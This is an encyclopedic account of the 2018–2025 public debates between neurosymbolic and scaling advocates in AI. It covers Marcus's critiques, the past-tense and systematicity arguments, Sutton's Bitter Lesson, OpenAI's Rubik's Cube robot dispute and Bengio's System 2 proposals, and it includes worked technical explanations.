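# Public debates between neurosymbolic and scaling advocates, 2018 to 2025

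## What the two sides disagreed about

Between 2018 and 2025, researchers in artificial intelligence and cognitive science argued in essays, on stage and on social media about what a neural network needs before it can reason reliably. A neural network is a program that passes numbers through many simple units along weighted connections. Deep learning trains networks with many layers of units by adjusting the weights to reduce error on data. One side held that networks need explicit machinery for manipulating symbols, like that of ordinary computer programs, and proposed neurosymbolic (or hybrid) systems that combine the two. The other side thought that networks could learn whatever reasoning requires.

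The debates concerned two separate questions, though audiences often heard them as one. The first was whether symbols have to be built in. The second was whether existing kinds of model would reach general intelligence if their makers kept increasing their size, training data and computing power. Participants did not divide neatly into two sides, because several of the best-known opponents of built-in symbols also doubted that scale would be enough.

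### Rules over variables and mappings from examples

In *The Next Decade in AI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2020) breaks symbol manipulation into four parts familiar from school algebra. Variables are placeholders such as x and y. Instances are particular values, such as 3 or 2.5. A binding ties a variable to an instance, so that x equals 3. Operations, such as addition or comparison, apply to variables whatever their values. For example, y = x + 2 gives 5 when x is 3 and 1,000,002 when x is a million, and the computer doesn't need to be shown the second case in advance. Marcus's example from hardware is the circular bit shift, in which a processor moves every binary digit in a row one place along and carries the last one round to the other end. The chip does this without learning, in exactly the same way the first time as the millionth.

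In the minimal sense, a symbol is a code that some other process uses, like the pattern of bits that stands for a letter. Marcus grants that all current systems, including neural networks, seem to have symbols in this sense. His objection is that most networks lack operations over variables.

A network instead learns its mapping from example pairs of inputs and outputs. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are close to the correct ones, without anyone writing down y = x + 2. The resulting function fits the examples and usually does well on similar inputs. Doing well on inputs that differ systematically from the training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution generalisation, is harder. Marcus had argued since the 1990s, based on a small experiment with the function f(x) = x, that common kinds of network fail at this.

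Networks have a compensating strength in learning vague categories from examples. Browning and LeCun recall in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence* (2022) that the older symbolic AI stalled because turning human expertise into rules was slow and expensive, and for vague categories it was hopeless. No one can write down the rule for what counts as a chair, but a network can learn to place pictures of chairs near one another and judge a new picture by its distance from the cluster. This learning is possible because the network's functions are differentiable. A small change in a weight makes a small change in the error, so training can calculate which way to adjust the weight to reduce the error. Discrete symbols don't allow this calculation. For this engineering reason, apart from any view about minds, many deep-learning researchers disliked the idea of adding a symbol-handling module to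 a network.

### The argument before 2018

The neural and symbolic approaches both date from the start of the field. In 1957 Frank Rosenblatt proposed the perceptron, a brain-inspired machine that would learn to classify visual patterns, while Allen Newell, John Shaw and Herbert Simon were reporting on Logic Theorist, a program that soon proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (Chauvet, 2018) describes how the symbolic approach then became dominant. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a one-layer perceptron cannot compute even "one or the other but not both", and through the 1970s funding and graduate programmes went to people who wrote symbolic programs. Newell and Simon generalised from their success to the physical symbol system hypothesis, which holds that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient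 means for general intelligent action". The claim was empirical, and part of the evidence for "necessary" was that nothing else worked nearly as well. *Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis* (Rosenbloom, 2023) points out that the success of deep learning removed that evidence.

Neural networks returned in 1986, when the psychologists Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, took a standard example of rule learning and tried to reproduce the behaviour without the rule. Young children first say "came" and "went" correctly. Then they start saying "comed" or "camed", and will produce "ricked" as the past tense of an invented verb "rick", which looks very much like they have discovered a rule (add *-ed*). Later they return to the correct irregular forms.

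The model coded each verb as a set of active input units, each standing for a snippet of the verb's sound. Every input unit was connected to every output unit, and all weights started at zero. Output unit i added up its weighted inputs, net_i = Σ_j a_j·w_ij, where a_j is 1 if input unit j is on and 0 if it is off. It then switched on with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−(net_i − θ_i)/T)), where θ_i is the unit's threshold and T controls how random its response is. If a unit stayed off when it should have come on, training slightly raised the weights from the active inputs and lowered the threshold, and it did the reverse if the unit came on wrongly.

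This was enough to reproduce the three stages. Rumelhart and McClelland then tested the network on 86 verbs that were not in its training. For 60 of the 72 regular ones, the correct past tense was among its strong responses, and it also produced "wept" and "clung". Its responses to "mail" included "membled", an error they conceded people are unlikely to make. They suggested that rules of grammar might describe what speakers do without being stored in their heads, just as a honeycomb's regular pattern arises when balls of wax press against each other, although the wax contains no statement of the pattern.

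Pinker and Prince replied in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988) with eight objections, among them that the model could not represent certain words, could learn rules found in no human language, and failed at the past tense itself. They also distinguished two kinds of connectionism, as the network approach to the mind was usually called, and the later debates kept using this distinction. In implementational connectionism, the network carries out the steps of a symbolic process, as a computer's circuits carry out a program, so the symbolic account stays exactly true at its own level. In eliminative connectionism, which Rumelhart and McClelland were defending, the network replaces the symbolic account. Nothing in the network corresponds to the steps of a program, and the rules are only a rough summary of its behaviour. Pinker and Prince allowed for positions in between, in which networks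 turn out to use symbols, but different ones from those linguists would have guessed.

In the same year Fodor and Pylyshyn made the objection general in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They argued that human thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". A mind that builds the meaning of a whole from its parts and their arrangement (compositionality) will have both abilities, since both sentences use the same parts. A mind that only stores associations could have one ability without the other. Connectionists could therefore leave out structured representations and fail to explain systematicity, or include them, along with processes that respond to the structure, and end up with another way of running a symbol system. That would interest biologists but would not be a new theory of the mind.

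Fodor and Pylyshyn also weakened the honeycomb argument by noting something later disputants tended to forget, that a symbolic machine need not contain any written rules. An engineer can wire the whole program into it. Only the data it works on, the structured expressions, must be explicit. Failing to find a rule inside a network therefore does not refute the symbolic view.

Connectionists answered that networks could have structure too. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that connectionists had made numerous attempts to give networks structured representations, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement. The best-known scheme, from Paul Smolensky in 1990, represents each word and each role as a vector (a list of numbers). For "cats chase dogs", it multiplies the vector for "cats" by the vector for *subject* and the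 vector for "dogs" by the vector for *object*, then adds the products: Σ_i f_i ⊗ r_i, where f_i is the word's vector, r_i is its role's vector, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other. This distinguishes the sentence from "dogs chase cats", whereas simply adding the word vectors would give the same total for both.

The debate over the past tense continued through the 1990s and beyond. McClelland and Patterson argued that children acquire the regular past tense gradually and with sensitivity to a verb's sound and meaning, as a network would, whereas a symbolic rule would produce a sudden, uniform change. Marcus, on the symbolic side, had already proposed a compromise with Steven Pinker and other colleagues in 1992, in which a rule handles regular verbs and a network-like memory handles irregular ones. The hybrids he called for after 2018 follow the same plan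 on a much larger scale.

By the mid-2010s deep learning was the most successful approach in nearly every area of AI, and its leaders were inclined to do away with symbols. *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI* (Marcus, 2022) collects their statements. In 2015 Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton ended a review in *Nature* by calling for the replacement of "rule-based manipulation of symbolic expressions by operations on large vectors". The same year, in a talk at Stanford, Hinton compared symbols to the luminiferous aether, the substance that nineteenth-century physicists wrongly believed light needed to travel through.

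### Do symbols have to be built in?

Marcus answered yes, or something close to it. He is an academic, a popular author and an entrepreneur, and his 2020 paper lists his affiliation as Robust AI, a company with the same name as the goal the paper sets for the field. So he had a commercial stake as well as a scientific one. Ernest Davis, his co-author on the book *Rebooting AI*, agreed with him.

Marcus drew some of his evidence from babies. In a 1999 experiment he ran with colleagues, seven-month-old infants who had heard syllables in an ABB pattern, such as "la ta ta", recognised the pattern in new syllables. He also argued that a learner needs less data if it has a suitable inductive bias, an assumption built in before it sees any data. LeCun's most famous invention, the convolutional network for images, works because it has such a bias.

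Marcus's position is softer than his opponents made it sound. He sorts systems into those with symbol manipulation built in, those that can acquire it from the right training, and those that can never fully acquire it. He put the deep learning of 2022 in the last group. He wrote that either symbol manipulation is innate, or something else, still undiscovered, is innate and makes it learnable. He also counts a system that learns to manipulate symbols as a hybrid, because he separates the question of how a system came about from how it works. On that definition, a system can be neurosymbolic without having symbol manipulation built in, which is one source of the later disputes over which current systems are neurosymbolic.

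Artur d'Avila Garcez of City, University of London, worked on neurosymbolic systems for two decades before they became fashionable, and his case is more practical. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020) accept that symbols can emerge through learning. Once a network has learned that its task is to add two handwritten digits, they see little reason to keep approximating the sum, because ordinary arithmetic is exact and works for every number. Their hybrids range from loosely coupled ones, in which a network passes its results to a separate reasoning program, to tightly integrated ones. True-or-false logic has no slope for training to follow, so Logic Tensor Networks let statements be true to a degree between 0 and 1 and include the logic in the error that training reduces.

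LeCun, Hinton and Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for the deep learning methods that Marcus was calling insufficient, were among those who said that symbols could be learned, but their positions differed. According to LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning, Hinton's aim is for a machine to use symbols properly in the world, whether or not anything inside it looks like algebra. Bengio wanted networks to carry out slow, deliberate reasoning and, by Marcus's account, denied in 2019 that this required symbol manipulation. LeCun and Browning accepted that human-like AI must manipulate symbols and disputed only that engineers have to build in that ability. They contrasted Marcus's view with one in which symbols are a late cultural invention, like maps, that people pick up with general learning abilities. On that view, a built-in module for symbols would be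 a bottleneck.

Evidence on this question has since improved a good deal. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, compare networks with people by the same standards and find the gap in compositionality "smaller than ever before", though changes as small as a misspelling can still cause errors. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, trained an explicitly symbolic model, based on Smolensky's scheme, to imitate a network's internal vectors. When they replaced the vectors with the imitations, the network behaved largely as before. They found such symbolic structure in seven large language models (LLMs), networks trained on text to predict what comes next. They could also edit this structure. For example, moving "polite" from the object of a sentence to its subject inside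 the model made the model behave as if its input had been the changed sentence. About 90 per cent of all such edits worked on the model they studied most closely.

Nobody had built that structure in, which is strong evidence against the claim that symbols must be there from the start. It gives little support to the eliminative view either, since the symbols appeared inside the network. McCoy and colleagues, including Smolensky, take the intermediate position he took in 1988, that networks approach symbol systems without ever quite becoming them. The innateness argument remains possible because people, who may well be symbol users by nature, wrote the training data, and an LLM is trained on orders of magnitude more language than any child hears.

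### Is scale enough?

The scaling hypothesis is that scaling up existing neural methods is enough, or nearly enough, to reach general intelligence. Its supporters worked mainly at OpenAI and DeepMind, companies that could afford to test it and stood to profit if it succeeded. The text usually cited for it is "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by reward). Marcus quotes the essay at length to disagree with it. Sutton wrote that seventy years of AI show that general methods which exploit computing power beat methods which build in human knowledge, "and by a large margin". DeepMind had recently made the same point with a Go program meant to learn "tabula rasa", without human knowledge of the game.

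Sutton's lesson is a weaker claim than the scaling hypothesis. It favours methods that improve with more computation but leaves open whether anyone has found the right ones yet. Marcus objected that its examples, such as board games and speech recognition, are closed tasks, whereas common sense involves handling situations that nobody listed in advance. OpenAI's case for scale came to depend on the measured scaling laws and on what larger models proved able to do.

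LeCun agreed with Marcus on this point. In the essay that defended learned symbols, Browning and LeCun wrote that "you can't build human-like intelligence just by scaling up", though they treated the matter as peripheral. LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which was training large models of its own, so the remark went against his employer's interests. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) lists him as executive chairman of a new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, and a professor at New York University. In April 2026, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he told an audience that large language models are not the future of AI. He had held that view for years, but by then he also had a business reason to hold it.

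## The first exchanges, 2018 to 2019

On 5 October 2017, Marcus and LeCun debated at New York University whether artificial intelligence needs more innate machinery. The announcement from the university's Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness, *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?*, called this a "nature-nurture" debate in the foundations of the field. The two were still on friendly terms. Marcus opened with a list of points they agreed on, which LeCun had approved earlier that day, and Marcus wrote in *Some things @GaryMarcus might say* that they had a good dinner afterwards. Relations soured three months later, when Marcus published a critique of deep learning.

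### Ten concerns and a remedy

Marcus posted *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) on 2 January. In its opening section he asked whether deep learning was approaching a wall. He quoted two insiders who had doubts of their own. François Chollet of Google, who wrote a well-known neural-network library, had said the previous December that work on vision and speech had reached diminishing returns. Hinton had told the news site Axios that he was "deeply suspicious" of back-propagation, the standard procedure for working out how each weight should change, even though he had helped pioneer it.

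In the paper, Marcus treated deep learning as mainly a statistical technique for classifying patterns from examples. He granted that with infinite data and computing power there might be little need for anything else, but his ten concerns are about a world where data are limited.

Some of Marcus's objections to deep learning concerned how much data a network needs and how far its learning carries over to new situations. People told that a "schmister" is a sister over the age of 10 but under 21 can immediately say whether they have one. Deep learning could not learn from a definition like this and worked best with thousands or millions of examples. What it learned could also be shallow. A widely shared video credited a DeepMind program for Atari games with realising that the best tactic in Breakout is to tunnel through the wall of bricks. But a more efficient successor to that program failed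 when researchers at the company Vicarious changed the height of the paddle or put a wall in the middle of the screen. Marcus also thought deep learning was better suited to Go, whose rules never change, than to politics or economics.

Marcus also raised concerns about structure and knowledge. Most language models of the time handled a sentence as a string of words, with no direct representation of clauses inside clauses. A system that misses the difference between "John promised Mary to leave" and "John promised to leave Mary" cannot work out who is leaving whom. A network could easily learn that taller children know more words, but not so easily that growing older causes both. There was also no straightforward way to give a network existing knowledge. One project trained a network on images of falling towers and left it to approximate the physics from pixels, although Newton's laws were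 available. Common-sense questions looked even harder, such as whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. As far as Marcus knew, nobody had even tried to tackle such questions with deep learning. This part of the paper is now the most outdated, since language models answer such questions easily.

The remaining concerns are about trust. A network has millions of weights, and its developers cannot say what any one stands for. Vision systems had mistaken black and yellow stripes for a school bus and a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle. Robin Jia and Percy Liang had inserted distracting sentences into the passages of a reading test, which lowered the average accuracy of sixteen models from 75 to 36 per cent. Aircraft designers build complex machines from simpler systems whose performance they can guarantee, but machine learning had no comparable method.

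Despite his criticisms, Marcus did not think that "we need to abandon deep learning". He called it one tool among many, comparing it to a power screwdriver for people who also need hammers and pliers. He proposed hybrids in which deep learning would handle perception and symbolic systems would handle inference and abstraction, and conceded that symbolic systems alone had often been brittle. He also wanted researchers to draw on developmental psychology when deciding what to build in, such as the notions of space, time and objects that infants may start with.

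Marcus suggested four challenges to push the field beyond classification. A program would watch an arbitrary video, or read a text, and answer open questions about it, such as what motivates the protagonist. It would answer school science questions that require inference beyond what a web search retrieves. It would play many games and carry over what it learned from one to the next. Finally, a robot would build things from instructions, from tents to IKEA shelves, without vast amounts of trial and error. Marcus set no pass mark or deadline for any of these, so they could not settle an argument as his later bets could.

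### Why the network answered 14

Marcus thought that many of the ten concerns were extensions of one problem, which he had demonstrated in 1997. He trained small networks to copy a number, which is the identity function f(x) = x. Each was a multilayer perceptron, with an input layer, a hidden layer and an output layer, and every unit connected to every unit in the next layer. Each input unit stood for one binary digit of the number, and each output unit for one digit of the answer. For 7, which is 4 + 2 + 1, the units for 4, 2 and 1 switched on.

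All the training numbers were even. In the worked example that Marcus gave in 2020 they are 2, 4, 8 and 10, and a typical network then responds to new numbers like this:

| New number | Input | Typical output |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0110 | 0110 (6) |
| 14 | 1110 | 1110 (14) |
| 3 | 0011 | 0010 (2) |
| 9 | 1001 | 1000 (8) |
| 15 | 1111 | 1110 (14) |

The network copies new even numbers perfectly and drops the final 1 from odd ones. The reason lies in how back-propagation changes the weights. The output unit for the last digit has the activity o = σ(Σ_j w_j·h_j + b). Here h_j is the activity of hidden unit j, w_j is the weight of its connection, b is an adjustable constant, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. In the textbook version of the procedure, each example changes a weight by

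Δw_j = η·(t − o)·o·(1 − o)·h_j,

where t is the correct output and η sets the size of the step. Every even number ends in 0, so t is always 0 and t − o is always negative. None of the other factors can be negative, because the hidden activities also lie between 0 and 1. Training can therefore only push these weights down, until the unit stays off more or less regardless of the input.

A similar problem occurs at the input end of the network. Back-propagation changes the weights leaving an input unit in proportion to that unit's value. The last digit is 0 in every training example, so the weights leaving its input unit keep their random starting values. Because those weights are untrained and the last output unit has been trained to stay off, the network outputs 1110, or 14, when it receives 1111.

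Adding more hidden units or layers does not change either of these facts, and Marcus found that neither addition helped. Success with the other digits does not carry over either, because each output unit has its own weights.

The answer 14 is also consistent with everything in the training data. The functions f(x) = x and g(x) = 2⌊x/2⌋, which rounds down to the nearest even number, give the same output for every even number, so no amount of training on even numbers could distinguish them. People choose the first because they assume that the last column works like the others, and the multilayer perceptron has no such inductive bias. The experiment is good evidence for Marcus's view that a learner needs something built in, but a bias towards treating all columns alike is much less than a full system of symbols.

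A change in the wiring can supply that bias. If every output unit computes σ(w·x_i + b) from its own input digit x_i, with the same w and b for all the digits, then what the network learns about copying a 1 in the other columns also applies to the last column, and it copies 15 correctly. LeCun's convolution similarly shares weights so that a network can recognise an object wherever it appears in an image. Marcus acknowledged that convolution solves this one class of problems, and in 2020 he added that the outcome depends heavily on details such as how the numbers are represented. He could also have said that shared weights are a simple operation over a variable, since the same calculation applies to every column. On that reading, an engineer who uses them has built in some simple symbol manipulation.

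The experiment therefore gives an exact result for one kind of network but cannot settle how later architectures behave. Many of these share weights extensively, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Marcus had better evidence about the networks of 2017 from Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni. They tested recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and reuse the same weights at each step. The networks generalised well when the test differed only a little from the training, but failed "spectacularly" when they had to combine parts systematically, so sharing weights was evidently not enough for systematic generalisation.

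### The replies

The first prominent reply came within two days, in at least ten tweets from Thomas Dietterich, one of the founders of machine learning. Synced's *Gary Marcus' Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018) reports that he called the paper "disappointing" and objected to its account of what deep learning is. He wrote that networks learn representations as well as mappings. His example was a translation network, which reads a sentence, represents it in memory and then generates a sentence in the other language. He said it did this better than anything symbolic AI had ever produced. He described deep learning as a new style of programming, "differentiable programming", whose reusable parts already included convolution and memory units.

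Much of the disagreement depends on that definition. Deep learning obviously needs a supplement if it means classifying patterns, but if it means any program that back-propagation can train, researchers can add the supplement and still call the result deep learning. Marcus's list of tentative steps towards hybrids included the differentiable neural computer, a network with a separate memory that it learns to use, and Dietterich could have counted the same system as deep learning.

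LeCun wrote that "Tom is exactly right" and suggested that Marcus had confused deep learning with supervised learning, in which every training example comes with a correct answer. He also said the paper contained "exactly zero" valuable recommendations. Marcus also quotes him as calling the paper "mostly wrong".

The complaint about supervised learning was not quite fair, because Marcus had also discussed networks that learn without labels by predicting the next frame of a video, as LeCun advocated. Marcus thought that such systems would still need a lot of data and lack explicit variables, and he saw no progress in them towards open-ended inference. Language models later learned in much the same way, by predicting the next token of text. Marcus was right that they would need enormous amounts of data, but he was wrong about inference, where they made great advances.

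In Wired's *How to Teach Artificial Intelligence Some Common Sense* (November 2018), LeCun agreed that deep learning needed too much training data, could not reason and had no common sense, and said he had been making these points for four years. He disagreed with Marcus about how to fix these problems, arguing that brains develop the ability to reason through interaction with the world, without built-in rules.

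LeCun had defended a similar position in a calmer setting on 2 February, when he and Christopher Manning discussed which innate priors to build into the architecture of deep learning systems. Abigail See moderated the discussion, held at Stanford's AI laboratory, and describes it in *Deep learning structure and innate priors* (2018). Manning saw built-in structure as a necessary good, while LeCun saw it as a necessary evil. Both views had some basis, since such structure can reduce the data a system needs at first but limit the system later if the designer's assumptions were wrong.

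Near the end, LeCun called language "sort of an epiphenomenon" of human intelligence. The blog post *LeCun: Language is the next frontier for AI—or not* singles out this remark. Marcus took much of his evidence from language, which may be why it impressed LeCun so little. The remark also fits LeCun's later doubts about language models.

Hinton rejected hybrids altogether. Marcus recalled in 2022 that around this time Hinton likened a focus on symbols to wasting time on petrol engines when electric ones were obviously the best way forward. The Next Web's *Hybrid AI systems are quietly solving the problems of deep learning* (2020) reports instead that he compared hybrid AI to combining electric motors with internal combustion engines. The first version implies that symbols are obsolete, and the second that combining them with neural networks makes no sense. Neither comparison is an argument,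 and the second is odd because carmakers had been selling petrol-electric hybrids for two decades.

The quarrel resumed in late November 2018. Bengio had told *Technology Review* that he wanted to extend deep learning to reasoning and causality, and Marcus tweeted the interview, welcoming it as a change of view. According to Marcus's essay *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (*Nautilus*, 2018), LeCun replied that Marcus hated deep learning and had no right to criticise it because he did not develop algorithms. Dietterich raised a more serious objection, that nobody had proved any limit on what deep learning could do. Marcus accepted this but still took the observed failures in reasoning and language as strong evidence of a limit.

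Marcus bases his positive case in the essay on ordinary software. Nobody would build a web browser by training a network on records of keystrokes and screens, because programmers can state the operations directly. The argument is convincing for browsers, but the dispute was over whether general intelligence is similar enough for it to apply. Marcus himself guessed that only some parts of general intelligence would map onto symbol manipulation.

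### The Bitter Lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), published on 13 March, shifted the debate from what networks lack to what researchers should spend their time on. The essay starts from the falling cost of computation. Sutton observes that most researchers work as if the computing power available to a program were constant, in which case human knowledge is one of the only ways to improve it. But over a slightly longer time than a typical project, far more computing power becomes available, and general methods outperform those built on human knowledge. Sutton finds this pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The lesson is bitter because researchers enjoy building in what they understand, and doing so works in the short term.

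Sutton's second general point, which *The bitter lesson of AI research* quotes, bears more directly on Marcus's programme. Sutton calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He wants researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries, and to build in only the methods a system can use to discover such things for itself. Just over a year earlier, Marcus had named space and objects among the candidates to be built in.

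Marcus supported his objection about closed tasks with the example of Apollo 13. A program can practise Go against itself indefinitely, but when the astronauts were running out of air, people had to devise a one-off fix for the air filter. Marcus doubted that reinforcement learning without built-in knowledge could solve such a problem. He was right that Sutton had little evidence from open-ended problems in 2019, but he gave less reason to expect that the pattern Sutton described would fail on them. Open-ended language was about to become the main test.

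Sutton argues against building in human knowledge of a particular domain, not against symbols as such. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, explored a tree of possible moves and used neural networks to evaluate the positions. Marcus counts the tree search as symbol manipulation and notes that the networks play worse without it. But tree search is also the kind of method Sutton favors, because it is general and improves with more computing power. His argument would count against a handwritten manual of Go strategy, whether it was stored as symbols or as network weights.

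### The Rubik's Cube hand

A robot built on a similar division of labour caused the loudest quarrel of 2019. On 15 October, OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019) announced that the company had trained a pair of neural networks to solve the puzzle with a human-like hand. An existing program, Kociemba's algorithm, computed the turns needed to solve the cube instead of the networks, and the hand had to carry them out.

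Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues describe the steps in the accompanying paper, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). Turning the top face was far easier than turning any other, so they reduced every move to a flip, which brings a different face to the top, and a quarter turn of that face. One network estimated the cube's position from three cameras, and another controlled the fingers. Both learned entirely in simulation. Whenever performance passed a threshold, the training software widened the range of simulated conditions, such as the cube's size and mass and the friction of the fingers. The resulting controller could operate a real hand, even when researchers prodded it with a stuffed giraffe.

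The hand succeeded in 60 per cent of attempts when the cube needed 15 turns and in 20 per cent when it needed 26, the hardest case. Attempts failed when the hand dropped the cube or ran out of time.

OpenAI had disclosed the solver's role in one sentence and a footnote of its announcement, and the paper states that the key problem was sensing and control, "*not* finding the solution sequence". Many readers got a different impression. *MIT Technology Review* titled its story *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik's Cube after creating its own training regime*, and the *Washington Post* headline described the hand as learning to do it on its own, just like a human.

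On 19 October Marcus tweeted a list comparing what OpenAI had said and implied with what it had done. Wiltz (2019) reports in *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community* that Marcus's chief complaint was that an algorithm had supplied the solution. He also objected to the low success rate, the lack of any test on other objects, and the use of a special cube with sensors that tracked how far each face had turned. He called the work itself impressive and suggested that "manipulating a Rubik's cube using reinforcement learning" would have been a better title.

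Wojciech Zaremba, OpenAI's head of robotics, answered that the team also had results for a cube without sensors, though weaker. Marcus claimed that without sensors the success rate for a fully scrambled cube was zero, and Zaremba replied, "Not true Gary." In their detailed analysis, *OpenAI's dexterous robotic hand*, Liang and Kurenkov side with Marcus on this point and put the rate with cameras alone at 0 per cent. They also credit OpenAI with contacting news outlets to correct inaccurate stories.

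OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, complained of "bad faith criticism", according to The Next Web's *Why a robot that can solve Rubik's Cube one-handed has the AI community at war*. Marcus, who had just published *Rebooting AI*, replied that he had been criticizing hype and advocating hybrid systems for 30 years, regardless of the book. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University found the research interesting but objected to "weapons-grade press releases" as the main way of spreading it.

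Much of the trouble came from the verb "solve", which can mean working out the moves or just making them. Another team had used it loosely before OpenAI did, in *Learning to Solve a Rubik's Cube with a Dexterous Hand* (July 2019), where a conventional solver also planned the moves and learned actions controlled the hand. That system solved 90.3 per cent of 1,400 scrambled cubes, though only in simulation and with the smaller 2×2×2 puzzle.

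In 2020 Marcus listed OpenAI's robot among successful hybrids, noting that the company had not presented it as one. Calling it a hybrid is fair. According to *A Smoldering Conflict Flares*, some of his critics maintained that with further training the robot could have learned to find the moves as well. The experiment doesn't show whether it could have, because OpenAI never tried this with the networks. OpenAI said it wanted to work on what was still difficult for machines, which in 2019 meant seeing and handling the cube. To find the moves, its engineers used an existing algorithm that was exact and reliable.

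## Bengio's System 2 proposals and the Montreal debate of 2019

In a keynote on 11 December 2019 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference held that year in Vancouver, Yoshua Bengio proposed ways for neural networks to learn step-by-step reasoning. Eight weeks earlier, OpenAI had used a conventional program for that kind of reasoning when planning its Rubik's cube moves. On 23 December, Bengio debated Marcus in Montreal. They agreed on much of what deep learning lacked, but continued to argue over the holidays about whether a system with those missing abilities would still be deep learning.

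### "Just get a bigger brain?"

Bengio (2019) opened *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning* by arguing that larger datasets, larger models and faster computers were not enough. He said networks still needed far more examples than people do, relied on humans to label those examples, and made stupid errors. *A Smoldering Conflict Flares* quotes the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who also expressed doubts in another keynote that week. He said that all the models the field knew how to train were about passing a test or winning a game with a score, and that much of what intelligent beings do is neither.

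The title of Bengio's talk uses the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's labels for fast, intuitive thought (System 1) and slow, deliberate thought (System 2). According to TechTalks' *System 2 deep learning* (2019), Bengio used driving as an example. People can hold a conversation while driving a familiar route, but in a strange city they read the signs, check the map and think about each turn, and usually find their way. Bengio placed the deep learning of 2019 in System 1 and wanted future deep learning to cover both.

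Coping with the strange city requires out-of-distribution generalisation. The standard theory of machine learning assumes that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution, and engineers shuffle their data to make this true. Bengio objected that shuffling destroys information about how the world changes. A machine that acts in the world cannot avoid such changes, because its own actions and those of people cause some of them. It must also combine what it knows in new ways. Bengio's slide gave the example of someone trapped in a car who breaks the window with a headrest.

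A learner cannot cope with every conceivable change, so it needs assumptions about which changes to expect. Bengio's proposals were inductive biases of this kind. He assumed that a single thought involves only a few variables, that the world consists of mostly independent mechanisms, and that a change usually affects only one or two of these mechanisms.

Bengio did not want to go back to symbolic AI to get these abilities. When an audience member called his approach a hybrid, he replied that he was not proposing to combine symbolic and neural systems. He argued in his slides that people have to write the rules of a classical system by hand, whereas networks learn efficiently from large amounts of data. He also objected that classical symbols have no grounding in perception and treat "cat" and "dog" as unrelated codes, whereas a network gives them similar vectors, so what it learns about one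 carries over to the other. His last objection was that classical programs handle uncertainty badly and lose time searching through huge numbers of possible inferences, when a trained network can predict which ones are worth trying.

### Attention and the consciousness prior

The technique behind most of the proposals was attention, which Bengio had helped to develop for machine translation. In the multilayer perceptron from Marcus's experiment, each unit always receives its input from the same units. Attention lets a network choose its inputs as it runs. Every available item has two vectors, a key that indicates what kind of thing it is and a value that holds its content. The part of the network that needs information produces a third vector, the query. The network compares the query with every key and takes a weighted average of the values:

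Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V.

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. The product QKᵀ scores how well each item's key matches the query. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. If three items score 4, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, so the output is nearly the first item's value. With a wider gap between the scores, the output is effectively a copy of that value. This is very close to a discrete choice, but back-propagation can still train the network because the weights vary smoothly.

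In the keynote, Bengio pointed out that the receiver in this scheme gets a value but has no record of what the value refers to or where it came from. He proposed sending the key along with the value as a "name". Other parts of the network could then keep track of named objects and refer to them later, a technique programmers call indirection.

Bengio (2017), in *The Consciousness Prior*, had sketched what a network might do with this. By consciousness he meant only the ability to attend to a few things and use them for speech, reasoning and action, and he set aside the question of subjective experience. The system has two internal states. The first is a very long vector h_t that summarises everything the system currently knows about its surroundings, which an encoder network F computes from the latest observation s_t and the previous summary:

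h_t = F(s_t, h_{t−1}).

The second is a very short vector c_t, the "conscious state". A second network C produces it by using attention to pick a handful of elements from h_t:

c_t = C(h_t, c_{t−1}, z_t).

The previous thought c_{t−1} and random noise z_t both influence the choice, and the noise lets the system explore different interpretations or plans. A third network then compares an earlier thought with the present state of the world and estimates whether the thought was true. Names help with this comparison because, if a prediction about a variable was badly wrong, a network that matches only by content may fail to find that variable again and so fail to learn from the mistake.

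Suppose the system watches a pile of blocks on a table. Predicting every pixel of the next image is nearly impossible for a network, since even people cannot predict exactly where each block will land. Predicting whether the pile will fall off the table is much easier and more useful. A short conscious state favours the second kind of prediction. It also pushes the encoder to represent the world in terms that make such predictions possible, since otherwise a few elements could not form a useful statement. Bengio noted that classical AI's facts and rules have the same form, with only a few concepts in each. He hoped that networks could gain the advantages of such statements without returning to symbolic forms of knowledge.

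By the time of the keynote he had given the idea a mathematical form, the sparse factor graph. It breaks the joint probability of all the high-level variables into a product of small pieces:

P(V) ∝ Π_j f_j(V_{S_j}),

where each factor f_j depends only on a small set S_j of the variables. One factor might link dropping a ball to the ball hitting the ground, and leave out the weather. The saving can be enormous. A full table for ten variables with ten possible values each has ten billion entries, but a factor that links three of them has only a thousand.

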